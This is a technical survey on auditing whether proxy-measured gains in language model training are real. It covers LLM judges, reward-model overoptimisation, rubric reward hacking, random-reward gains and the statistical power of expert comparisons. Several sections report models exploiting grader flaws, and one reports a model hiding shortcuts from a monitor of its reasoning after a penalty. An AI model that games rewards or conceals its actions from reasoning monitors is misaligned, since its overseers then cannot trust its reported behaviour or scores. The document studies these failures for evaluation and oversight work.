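# Allocating scarce expert audits to detect spurious proxy gains across many training configurations

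## Cheap scores, expert judgements and spurious gains

Auditing proxy gains is a sampling problem in language model evaluation. A developer starts from an existing model, the baseline, and trains many variants of it with different data, rewards or training algorithm settings. Every variant answers the same test prompts as the baseline, and software scores all the answers. The developer would rather have experts judge the answers, but they have time for only a small share. Someone has to decide which answers the experts should read and what their findings mean for the rest.

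Expert time is scarce because careful judgement is slow. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on professional work from 44 occupations. Experts compared pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced each one. A comparison took over an hour on average, and each model needed nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks. Experts agreed with one another 71 per cent of the time, and a far cheaper and faster automated grader agreed with them 66 per cent of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider the grader a full substitute for experts, even though the two figures are close.

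Machine translation has the same difficulty on a larger scale. The 2025 round of WMT, an annual competition, drew 36 teams and covered 32 language pairs. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) reports automatic scores for every entry. The organisers chose half the language pairs for human evaluation. Within those pairs, the budget typically covered 18 systems, which they picked largely by automatic score. Systems they did not pick keep their automatic rank as their official result. The organisers also warn that some entrants had optimised their systems for the metrics used to produce the ranking.

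Automated research agents now increase the number of configurations that need checking. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents produced more training methods than a person could inspect by rerunning them. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026), ten agents ran about 18 training trials an hour with no human choosing among the proposals.

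### Definitions

A *configuration* is a base model together with the data, reward and hyperparameters (numerical settings such as the learning rate) used to train it. A *cell* is one configuration evaluated on one task in one language. The cell is the unit that an audit covers or leaves out.

The unit must be this fine because a proxy that works in one setting may fail in another. The WMT organisers had no evidence that their main metrics were reliable for Bhojpuri and Maasai, so they used a cruder measure of overlap with a reference translation for those languages. A proxy's usefulness also depends on the model being trained. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proves that a reward model that works well for training one language model can provide almost no training signal for another, because it gives nearly the same score to all of that model's likely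 outputs.

A *proxy score* is a cheap automatic measure of quality, available for every output. It may come from an LLM judge (a language model instructed to grade outputs), a reward model (a network trained to predict human preferences, which often also supplies the training signal) or an automatic metric like those used in translation. An *expert judgement* is a qualified person's verdict on an output or a pair of outputs. In an *audit*, experts judge outputs from chosen cells to test whether the gains there are real. Their judgements serve as the reference, even though experts sometimes err.

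The *proxy gain* in a cell is the improvement over the baseline as the proxy measures it. The *true gain* is the improvement as experts measure it. The *proxy gap* is the proxy gain minus the true gain.

Suppose in one cell a configuration summarises clinic leaflets in Swahili. An LLM judge compares the new summary with the baseline's on 200 leaflets and picks the new one 120 times, a win rate of 60 per cent. Two equally good models would each win half the time, so the proxy gain is 10 percentage points. The distance of a win rate from 50 per cent is its *margin*, here 0.10. Experts read the same 200 pairs and pick the new summary 104 times, or 52 per cent, so the true gain is 2 points and the proxy gap is 8.

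The subtraction makes sense only because both gains are win rates. A reward model's scores are in arbitrary units, so a team would first have to turn them into wins and losses, for instance by counting the prompts on which the new output scores higher.

A gain is *spurious* if its true counterpart is zero, negative or below a threshold that the team fixed in advance. The true Swahili gain is a fifth of the size that the judge's verdicts suggested. It counts as real if the threshold is zero but spurious if the threshold is 3 points, so a team that sets its threshold after seeing the expert results can choose which label the gain gets.

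### Why a high correlation does not validate a gain

Teams commonly validate a proxy once, before they rely on it. They have people grade a set of outputs, then compute the correlation between the human and proxy grades, or the share of pairs that both rank in the same order. A high figure is good evidence that the proxy tracks quality on outputs of that kind, but a gain on the proxy is not necessarily a gain in quality.

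To see why, write the proxy score of each output as its expert score plus an error. Average over each model's outputs, subtract the baseline's average from the new model's, and the result is:

proxy gain = true gain + (mean error on the new model's outputs − mean error on the baseline's outputs)

The term in brackets is the proxy gap. An error common to both models cancels out, so a judge that marks every answer five points too high produces no gap. A gap appears when the mean error differs between the two models, and training can cause this because it changes the outputs. If a judge overrates long answers and training makes the answers longer, the proxy gain rises whether or not the answers have improved. A correlation computed on the earlier, shorter answers cannot reveal this.

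Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, describe a common sequence in which the judge ranks configuration A above B, the team ships A, and users hate it. This happens because judges often reward length and elaboration regardless of quality. They propose using a small expert sample for each configuration to check that the mean error has not changed. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) describes an extreme form of this problem, known in medicine as the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate measure and the surrogate has a positive effect on the outcome that matters, but the treatment still harms that outcome.

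Optimisation makes the proxy's error more likely to change, since it pushes the model towards whatever outputs the proxy scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) built their definition of reward hacking on this in *Correlated Proxies*. They call a reward function a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, meaning the system before optimisation. In a traffic simulator, for example, average vehicle speed is a fair proxy for short commutes as long as the cars drive normally. When they trained systems to maximise such proxies in four realistic settings, including traffic control and the training of a language model on human preferences, the correlation broke down and the true reward fell below the base policy's. Similarly, the weak automatic grader in Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking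 in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, agreed with a stronger panel on 76 to 82 per cent of criteria before training, then credited more and more criteria that the panel rejected.

The initial correlation is still useful. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalizing movement away from the base policy can guarantee some true improvement, and that a better-correlated proxy needs a weaker penalty. A good correlation therefore leaves some room to move away from the baseline, and a configuration that has moved far has less of that room left.

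*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reward model's accuracy can be a poor predictor of the result of training. The researchers trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. The correlation between how accurately a reward model ranked outputs and the true gain from training with it stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even for accuracy measures designed to ignore harmless errors. However, another reward model stood in for the true reward, so no human judged the gains. A small true gain also need not mean that training exploited errors in the proxy. Razin and colleagues show that training can be very slow under a perfectly accurate reward model if its scores barely separate the outputs, in which case the proxy gain is small too. Still, the experiment is evidence against approving a configuration without further checks because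 its reward model did well on a benchmark.

The overall correlation has a second weakness, which exists even before training. A gain compares two answers to the same prompt, but a correlation over all outputs also reflects differences between prompts. Some prompts are hard for every model, so the judge and the reference both give low scores. That agreement raises the correlation but doesn't show which of two answers is better.

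*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured the effect on 5,000 prompts with four candidate answers each. The judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but at only 0.27 within prompts. Picking the judge's top answer captured 21 per cent of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought over a random one. Coarse scoring was part of the problem, because the judge used only about 20 distinct values and two-thirds of the pairs tied. If four answers are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge ties them all, choosing among them at random yields about 0.74 on average, instead of the 0.90 available.

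The composition of the test set matters too. When Landesberg added deliberately bad answers, which any judge can spot, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 while the judge did no better on the close cases. A further test put five judges through a common sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible improvement captured |
|---|---|---|---|
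| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The better judges reduce the problem but do not remove it. However, these figures concern the choice of a single answer, whereas a cell's gain is an average over many prompts. Landesberg accepts that overall measures can suit the comparison of whole models, and does not cover training against the judge. Random errors cancel over enough prompts, so a judge that is poor on single pairs may still give a usable average. Errors that favour one model's style remain however many prompts the team adds. An audit has to find these errors, because neither the overall correlation nor the correlation within prompts isolates them.

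### Four questions, four samples

"Are the gains real?" can mean several things, and the choice of cells and outputs to audit depends on which is meant. In *Demonstration Experiments*, Imbens, Masoero and colleagues (2026) distinguish four roughly parallel aims for experiments: estimating an average effect, studying how the effect varies, finding the best policy, and merely showing that some effect exceeds a threshold somewhere. For the last aim, they find that shifting samples towards promising options as results come in can detect far more than an equal split, provided the effects differ. Shifting brings little when there is a single treatment, a single outcome and a uniform population.

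To learn how much the proxy inflates gains in general, a team can estimate the average gap over all its cells. It should draw cells at random and can take just a few comparisons from each, because estimating the average doesn't require enough judgements to assess any single cell. The average gap can be small even when the proxy is badly wrong in a few cells.

Finding out which cells are bad is more demanding, because each cell judged needs enough comparisons to support a verdict. A thin random sample won't provide enough, so the team has to concentrate its experts on fewer cells, and it helps to start with those most likely to be bad. A sample that over-represents suspicious cells will overstate the average gap unless the analysis corrects for this.

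Sometimes only one cell matters, such as a medical assistant in Portuguese that is due for release next week. Experts in that task and language should judge whether it is safe to release by reviewing outputs typical of its intended use. Judgements from other cells can raise or lower suspicion, but the direct evidence has to come from the cell itself.

When a team is searching for the best configuration, the configurations compete with one another and the baseline matters less. Experts should compare the front-runners on the same prompts, and the team can drop the clear losers early. *Experimental Design for Policy Choice* (2026) distinguishes the econometric literature on estimating effects efficiently from the literature on choosing a policy, and derives experimental designs for choosing. If the proxy overstates every configuration by the same amount, their order doesn't change, so the proxy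 may still identify the best one correctly. Landesberg and Narayan likewise say that a ranking requires the proxy's errors to preserve the order of the configurations, whereas a claim about how good one of them is requires the mean error to be zero after calibration.

A sample collected for one of these purposes can mislead when used for another. This usually happens when a team sends only its winning configuration to the experts. The team learns something about that configuration but little about the average gap, because it picked the configuration with the highest proxy score, and the highest of many noisy scores is biased upward even when the proxy itself is unbiased. Chen and colleagues give this warning about their own headline number, the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

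### An invented example: 240 cells

A hypothetical team evaluates 6 configurations on 5 tasks in 8 languages, for a total of 240 cells. In each cell, the proxy gives the new model a 60 per cent win rate over the baseline, so the team can't use the proxy gains to decide which cells to suspect.

In 24 of the cells the gain is spurious, meaning that unlimited expert comparisons would show a win rate of 50 per cent. In the other cells they would show 60 per cent, the same as the proxy. The team does not know how many cells have spurious gains or which ones they are, and it can pay for 4,000 expert comparisons.

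## Where proxy gains have proved spurious

In published experiments, the amount by which a proxy overstates a gain has ranged from almost nothing to more than the whole proxy gain, depending on the grader, the task, the starting model and the length of training. A team is therefore unlikely to be able to correct the proxy by measuring this gap in a few random cells and subtracting the same amount everywhere. What an audit finds also depends heavily on which cells it covers.

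Most of these experiments used a stronger model as the reference, because human verdicts at every stage of training would have cost too much. A stronger model can make the same mistakes as the proxy, which would make the measured gap too small.

### How far optimisation has gone

Training against a reward model tends to improve the outputs at first and make them worse later. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this pattern, and later work builds on it. A reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled pairs of answers in place of people, and the researchers used the labels to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model, using reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and scored the results with the large one. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers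 and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest.

To express how far optimisation had moved the model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the new model's output probabilities differ from the old one's. With d as the square root of that divergence, the true reward relative to the starting model followed two formulas:

best-of-n sampling: true reward = d(α − βd)

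reinforcement learning: true reward = d(α − β log d)

The constant α reflects how fast true reward rises at first, and β how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. In the best-of-n formula, true reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, while the proxy score keeps rising. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same effect, so a team can't set one safe divergence for configurations trained by different methods.

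Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. They treat optimisation as picking the best of many candidate answers whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Two things limit the pick. A model that may move only a divergence K from its starting point can gain at most σ√(2K). The preference data set the other limit, since M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which only a fraction p suits any given prompt. The data cannot help to choose among answers outside that group. Together:

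true gain ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

Once the divergence K exceeds roughly log(pM), the data can no longer guide further optimisation, which then risks a decline. Because this limit is logarithmic, ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence, roughly what best-of-n adds when n grows tenfold.

In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak true gain rose with the square root of log M, as predicted. The formula explained about 95 to 99 per cent of the variation, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest reward model. The researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the reference, and they selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of running full reinforcement learning. Even so, if two configurations have equal proxy gains, an auditor has more reason to suspect the one whose reward model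 learned from less data, or the one that moved further from the baseline by the same method.

The same rise and fall appears when an LLM judge supplies the reward. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, each prompt comes with a rubric, which is a list of criteria. A judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share met. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained three sizes of the Qwen3 model on medical and science rrubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs twenty times as much, graded the model's answers to questions from separate benchmarks. On medical questions, the largest model's score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72 per cent.

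| Model size (parameters) | Medical: peak | Medical: steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| 4 billion | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |

All the figures are the stronger judge's scores. The fall from the peak was 3 to 5 points in medicine and 16 to 22 points in science, and it did not shrink steadily as the models grew. Yet all these runs scored between 92 and 98 per cent on the training rubrics. As a remedy, the researchers tried leaving out a random part of the rubric at each step. Leaving out about half the criteria raised the largest model's late science score from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent, but the training reward was nearly the same in the two configurations (94.8 and 95.7 per cent).

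A judge whose only error was to score too high by a fixed amount could not have produced these curves, because its scores would rise and fall with the stronger judge's. Yang and colleagues concede that the stronger judge's errors might have changed as the answers changed, and no human graded the answers.

### The grader and the task

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions and on science questions, changing only the grader within each domain. Each domain had one run with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and one with a strong grader (GPT-OSS-120B). Their reference was a panel of three frontier models. At checkpoints 25 steps apart, they counted how many of the criteria newly credited by the training grader all three panel members rejected.

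With the weak grader, the rejected share grew from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend. In medicine with the weak grader, it also rose by about 25 percentage points for larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

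The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but both made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. Both passed a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them, counted content that the answer only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the precise claim.

The study used human experts only to check the graders. The experts marked about 6,400 criteria across 200 medical and science prompts. On a measure of agreement with the experts that gives passes and fails equal weight, the panel members and the strong grader scored between 79 and 81 out of 100, while the weak grader scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. A team that saw only those figures might reasonably have chosen the weak grader because it was cheaper. But the experts had marked answers from older GPT-4 models, so they did not check the graders on the outputs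 that training later produced.

A strong grader does not make up for omissions in the rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, the three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they applied the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90 per cent of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and very little penalised errors or padding. Experts who applied the same rubric would miss the same faults, so an audit also needs their overall judgement of the answer.

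The two rubric studies are not independent, since both come from Scale AI and share a collection of rubrics and a weak grader. A third group, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), planted the judge's flaw itself. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they added a bonus to a judge's score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature: certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus on an instruction-following dataset and a health dataset, for a total of eight runs.

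Six of the eight runs learned to exploit the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478. Runs exploited the format bonus only on the instruction data and the bonus for blessings only on the health data. For each bonus, the base model and the flaw were the same on both datasets, so an auditor could not have used either to decide which dataset to check. Exploitation tended to begin sooner when the rewarded feature accompanied good answers early in training.

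The damage showed up on some benchmarks but not others. Training on health data with the self-praise bonus lowered the model's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without the bonus raised it to 47.4. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark scored by an LLM judge, the model trained on instruction data scored 10.5 with the bonus and 8.5 without it. A second automatic benchmark can therefore fail to reveal a spurious gain, or even give the model a higher score for it.

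Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of faulty graders. In one study, 10 runs on maths problems differed only in their random seed, and 5 of them collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge wrongly accepted. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than its frequency, since random errors mostly slow learning but an error that the model can learn to trigger may ruin it. In one controlled test, a checker that wrongly rewarded the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent.

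Such triggers work much more often on some judges than on others. According to the same survey, Llama-3-70B wrongly approved meaningless symbols and stock opening phrases 80.6 per cent of the time on average, compared with 14.6 per cent for GPT-4o and 6.0 per cent for o1. Larger judges did not reliably make fewer of these errors.

Penalties can mislead in the same way as rewards. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. An auditor who read only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement, so in such cases experts have to check what the model did as well as what it wrote.

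### Tasks with checkable answers

Automatic checkers make mistakes even in maths and code, where a program can compare an answer with a key or run the code against tests. Rule-based maths checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5 per cent of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. A model can therefore raise its score by learning the notation the checker expects, without getting better at maths. Changing how the final answer is extracted can alone shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.

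Code tests tend to err by passing faulty programs. Running 80 times as many tests on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, lowered measured pass rates by up to 19 to 29 per cent. An automated attacker found known-incorrect fixes that passed the tests on 28.5 per cent of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, which uses bugs from real software projects. In a training experiment on another benchmark, MBPP, incomplete tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20.

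Stricter tests can fail correct programs. Inspection showed that only about half of the MBPP programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones were wrong. Human code review is therefore useful both for confirming that a gain is spurious and for showing that a gain is real when stricter tests suggest otherwise.

### Random rewards and the starting model

A benchmark score can rise even when the training reward contains no information. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. The gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems. These experiments scored answers against an answer key, so the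 extra MATH-500 answers were correct, but they may not show better mathematical ability.

Researchers have proposed three explanations. The first concerns clipping, which limits how much one training update can change a token's probability. The limit is proportional to the token's current probability, so likely tokens can gain more probability than unlikely ones. This could strengthen a habit the model already had, such as reasoning in code.

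The second explanation is contamination: the test problems were in the training data. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 per cent of them, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both accounts. They calculate that clipping has too small an effect to teach the model anything, and they also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. They attribute the gains to the strength of the starting model, because a model that is usually right produces few wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. But they too tested mainly on MATH-500.

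Strength alone cannot explain the results in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026). Mao, Yu and colleagues trained two checkpoints of one OLMo-2 model, from just before and just after the start of a training phase with more task-focused data. Both checkpoints learned from the same stored answers with the same random rewards, 16 times for each set of answers. When trained on the earlier checkpoint's answers, the earlier checkpoint gained an average of 0.6 points and the later one gained 4.5. When trained on the later checkpoint's answers, they gained 2.9 and 13.7 points, respectively.

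The result also depended on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, a later checkpoint rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent in its best run. Without the instruction, every measurement stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent.

The test problems in these experiments were synthetic, so leaked questions cannot be the whole explanation, and the dispute remains open. Gains also varied widely between runs. In the first experiment, one run of the later checkpoint rose from 13.5 to 80 per cent, although the average gain in its group was 4.5 points. A developer who kept only the best seed would have credited the reward with a gain of 66.5 points. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers include a run with random rewards for comparison, test more than one model family and use problems published after the model's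 training.

### Translation systems and their own metrics

Some of the few comparisons with human scores come from machine translation. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) studied systems that are developed using a metric and then evaluated on the same metric or a related one. In one experiment, they generated 20 candidate translations of each sentence with a model called Tower and used a metric to choose one. The baseline was Tower's ordinary output.

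For English to Chinese, selection by COMET, a neural metric trained to predict human ratings, raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4. A difference of that size would normally mean that people preferred the new system more than 90 per cent of the time. But chrF fell from 43.2 to 39.8 and BLEU from 44.5 to 40.2; both metrics count overlap with a reference translation. BLEURT, another neural metric, also fell slightly. For Chinese to English, selection by Prometheus 2, an LLM judge, similarly raised the judge's own score from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell.

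Overlap metrics are crude, so their decline alone would not prove that the gain was spurious. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared COMET with human scores from the 2024 WMT competition, also for English to Chinese. They found that COMET's scores were distorted relative to human scores for a system that had used COMET to select its output.

Switching to another metric offers limited protection against spurious gains, because most neural metrics were trained on similar data and share biases. In all the other language pairs that Pombal and colleagues tested, selection by a neural metric raised scores on all the neural metrics but lowered them on the overlap metrics.

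The effect was milder when a metric was used only to choose the training data. The researchers trained a small model, Gemma-2B, on 80,000 examples selected by one of three metrics from a pool of 10 million. These models beat one trained on a random sample on most metrics, so the gain was probably real. However, each of the three metrics scored the model trained on its own selection highest, so none of them could be used to tell which configuration was best.

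### Judges across languages

A team that works in many languages needs to check whether an LLM judge applies the same standard in all of them. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested five models as judges on five tasks in 25 languages. Each judge saw the same items in every language. The answers being judged were the datasets' own reference answers, so the right verdict was always "correct".

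The verdicts' average consistency across languages, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was about 0.3, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For GPT-4o's yes-or-no verdicts, kappa ranged from 0.17 on translation to 0.54 on summarisation, with 0.24 on maths and 0.37 on question answering. Verdicts in European languages matched those in English best. On question answering, the pairwise kappa for Spanish and German lay between 0.30 and 0.61, and it was lower for languages with little training data, such as Telugu. Aya Expanse, a judge built for multilingual use, did no better overall.

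Kappa can make a judge look worse than it is, because it drops when nearly all verdicts are the same and chance alone would produce high agreement. GPT-3.5, for example, judged 97.7 per cent of the question-answering items correctly but had a kappa of only 0.14. The judges also date from 2024 or earlier. A judge that is uniformly stricter in Telugu causes no proxy gap there, because a shared error cancels out. Fu and Liu's results show that a judge validated in English may behave differently in other languages, but they do not show that gains in low-resource languages are spurious.

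Few researchers check whether proxy gains are real. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found 650 papers on language technology that mention LLM judges, of which only 33 used one to evaluate outputs in multilingual or low-resource settings. In those papers, researchers tended to trust the judge too readily, and most relied on a single judge.

### Features that went with failure

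The table lists the conditions under which gaps were larger or proxies less reliable. A team can build a risk score from these conditions, but their absence is weak evidence that a gain is real. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen models, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

| Feature | More trouble | Less trouble | Reference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
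| Optimisation pressure | Late in training, when the science score had fallen up to 22 points below its peak | Early in training, when both judges' scores rose | One stronger model | Yang and colleagues |
| Judge strength | Weak grader: 65–75% of new credits rejected by the end | Strong grader: 15–28% rejected throughout | Three stronger models, checked against experts | Mahmoud and colleagues |
| Shared metric | The metric picks the final output | The metric only filters training data | Other metrics; human scores for one language pair | Pombal and colleagues |
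| Model family | Qwen2.5-Math: +21.4 points from random rewards | Llama and OLMo2: little gain or a loss | Answer keys | Gupta and Joshi |
| Language resources | Languages with little training data, such as Telugu | European languages, such as Spanish and German | Datasets' reference answers | Fu and Liu |
| Task verifiability | LLM judges and incomplete code tests, which accept bad answers | Maths checkers, which mostly reject good ones | Answer keys, extended tests and some inspection | Gupta and Joshi |

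## How many expert judgements one configuration needs

Because the proxy gap varies so much between settings, a team often needs to assess a particular configuration separately. The number of expert comparisons this takes depends mainly on how far the true win rate is from the value the team wants to rule out. A few hundred comparisons can distinguish a win rate of 60 per cent from an even split, but 52 per cent takes several thousand.

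### Power and margin

Suppose experts compare the new model's answer with the baseline's on n prompts and pick one winner per prompt. Even if the models are equally good, the wins will rarely split exactly in half. A statistical test therefore starts from a *null hypothesis*, here that the true win rate is 50 per cent, and rejects it only if the observed rate is further from 50 per cent than chance would usually produce. The *false alarm rate* is the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis, and researchers usually set it at 5 per cent. *Power* is the probability of detecting a real difference of a stated size.

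The observed win rate varies between samples with a standard error of about 1/(2√n), which is 5 percentage points for 100 comparisons. With two equal models, the observed rate lands more than 1.96 standard errors from 50 per cent, in one direction or the other, in 5 per cent of samples. That distance is the cut-off for a two-sided test. For 90 per cent of samples to pass the cut-off, the true win rate must lie another 1.28 standard errors beyond it. Writing δ for the margin:

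δ = (1.96 + 1.28) / (2√n), so n = (1.96 + 1.28)² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63 / δ²

Halving the margin quadruples the number of judgements.

| True win rate | Margin | Judgements for 80% power | Judgements for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.15 | 87 | 117 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 196 | 263 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 785 | 1,050 |
| 52% | 0.02 | 4,900 | 6,600 |

The formula is approximate but good enough for planning. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether LLM judges favour their own medical answers, calculated that detecting a 65 per cent win rate with 90 per cent power requires about 114 observations.

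In the invented example, the real gains have a margin of 0.10. If the team divided its 4,000 comparisons equally among the 240 cells, each cell would get about 17, and a test on 17 comparisons would detect such a gain only about one time in eight. At 263 comparisons per cell, the budget covers 15 cells.

Researchers in language technology paid little attention to statistical power until recently. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, examined human evaluations in 41 papers from a 2019 conference and found that 69 per cent of the experiments used 100 items or fewer. The most common design had three raters and 100 items. In simulations with typical variation between raters and items, that design had adequate power only for differences of at least a fifth of the rating scale. Summarisation studies also used small samples. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues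 (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, put the usual size at 50 to 100 summaries and estimated that, for two systems of similar quality, power was about 0.20 with 100 summaries and 0.50 with 500.

Low power also distorts the differences a test detects. With 100 comparisons, a result is significant only if one model wins at least 61. If the new model's true win rate is 55 per cent, it reaches 61 wins about 13 per cent of the time, and each of those results shows at least twice its true margin. Card and colleagues warn that significant findings from small samples tend to exaggerate the true effect and sometimes reverse its direction. A small expert study that appears to confirm a proxy gain is therefore weak evidence of the gain's size.

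### Testing for a gain and testing the proxy's claim

An auditor can test whether experts see any gain, or whether the true gain is smaller than the proxy gain. The null hypothesis for the first test is a true win rate of 50 per cent. For the second, it is a true win rate equal to the proxy's, such as 60 per cent. Teams often confuse the two tests, although the same data can settle one without settling the other.

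In the Swahili cell, experts preferred the new summary in 52 per cent of 200 pairs, against the judge's 60 per cent. If these leaflets are a sample of all those the model might summarise, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true win rate runs from about 45 to 59 per cent. The interval excludes 60, so the judge probably overstated the gain, though a fuller test would also allow for chance in the judge's own figure. Because the interval includes 50, the team cannot tell whether a smaller gain exists.

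Both null hypotheses can also be false. If the true win rate is 55 per cent, the real gain is half the size of the proxy gain, and a large enough sample will show this. Each of the two tests then has to detect a difference of 5 points, which takes about 1,050 judgements for 90 per cent power.

### Why a non-significant result settles nothing

With 17 comparisons, a test for any gain will usually be non-significant whether the true win rate is 50 or 60 per cent, so a non-significant result is little evidence that the gain is spurious. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) argues that researchers should report such comparisons as underpowered rather than as evidence that the models are equal.

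To show that two things are nearly equal, researchers start by assuming that they differ by a meaningful amount, then test whether the data reject that assumption. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes the standard method, two one-sided tests. The researchers first choose the smallest difference that would matter, in their case 3 points on a 100-point quality scale. They then have to reject both the hypothesis that the true difference is +3 or more and the hypothesis that it is −3 or less. This means the 90 per cent confidence interval must lie entirely between −3 and +3.

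An auditor usually needs to test only one of these directions, because a new model that is much worse than the baseline also has a spurious gain. Testing only one direction takes fewer labels. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which compares LLM judges with human annotators, found that an equivalence test needs substantially more items than a test that only checks that the judge is not much worse.

The team therefore fixes a threshold for the true gain before the experts judge anything, and computes a 90 per cent confidence interval afterwards. The gain is spurious if the whole interval lies below the threshold, and real if the whole interval lies above it. If the interval contains the threshold, the cell is undecided, and the team should report it that way. The Swahili interval runs from about 46 to 58 per cent, so the cell is undecided whether the threshold is zero or 3 points.

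The sample size now depends on the distance between the true win rate and the threshold. With a 5 per cent chance of error on each side and 90 per cent power, n is about 2.14 / distance². The choice of threshold shifts the burden between empty gains and real ones:

| Threshold for the true gain | Judgements to show that a true 50% lies below it | Judgements to show that a true 60% lies above it |
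|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 2,380 | 437 |
| 5 points | 857 | 857 |
| 8 points | 335 | 5,350 |

A threshold of zero gain, or a 50 per cent win rate, is a poor choice for finding empty gains, because no number of judgements will reliably place a true win rate of exactly 50 per cent below it. Raising the threshold to 53 per cent makes this possible, but a true win rate of 52 per cent would still take more than 21,000 judgements to place below it.

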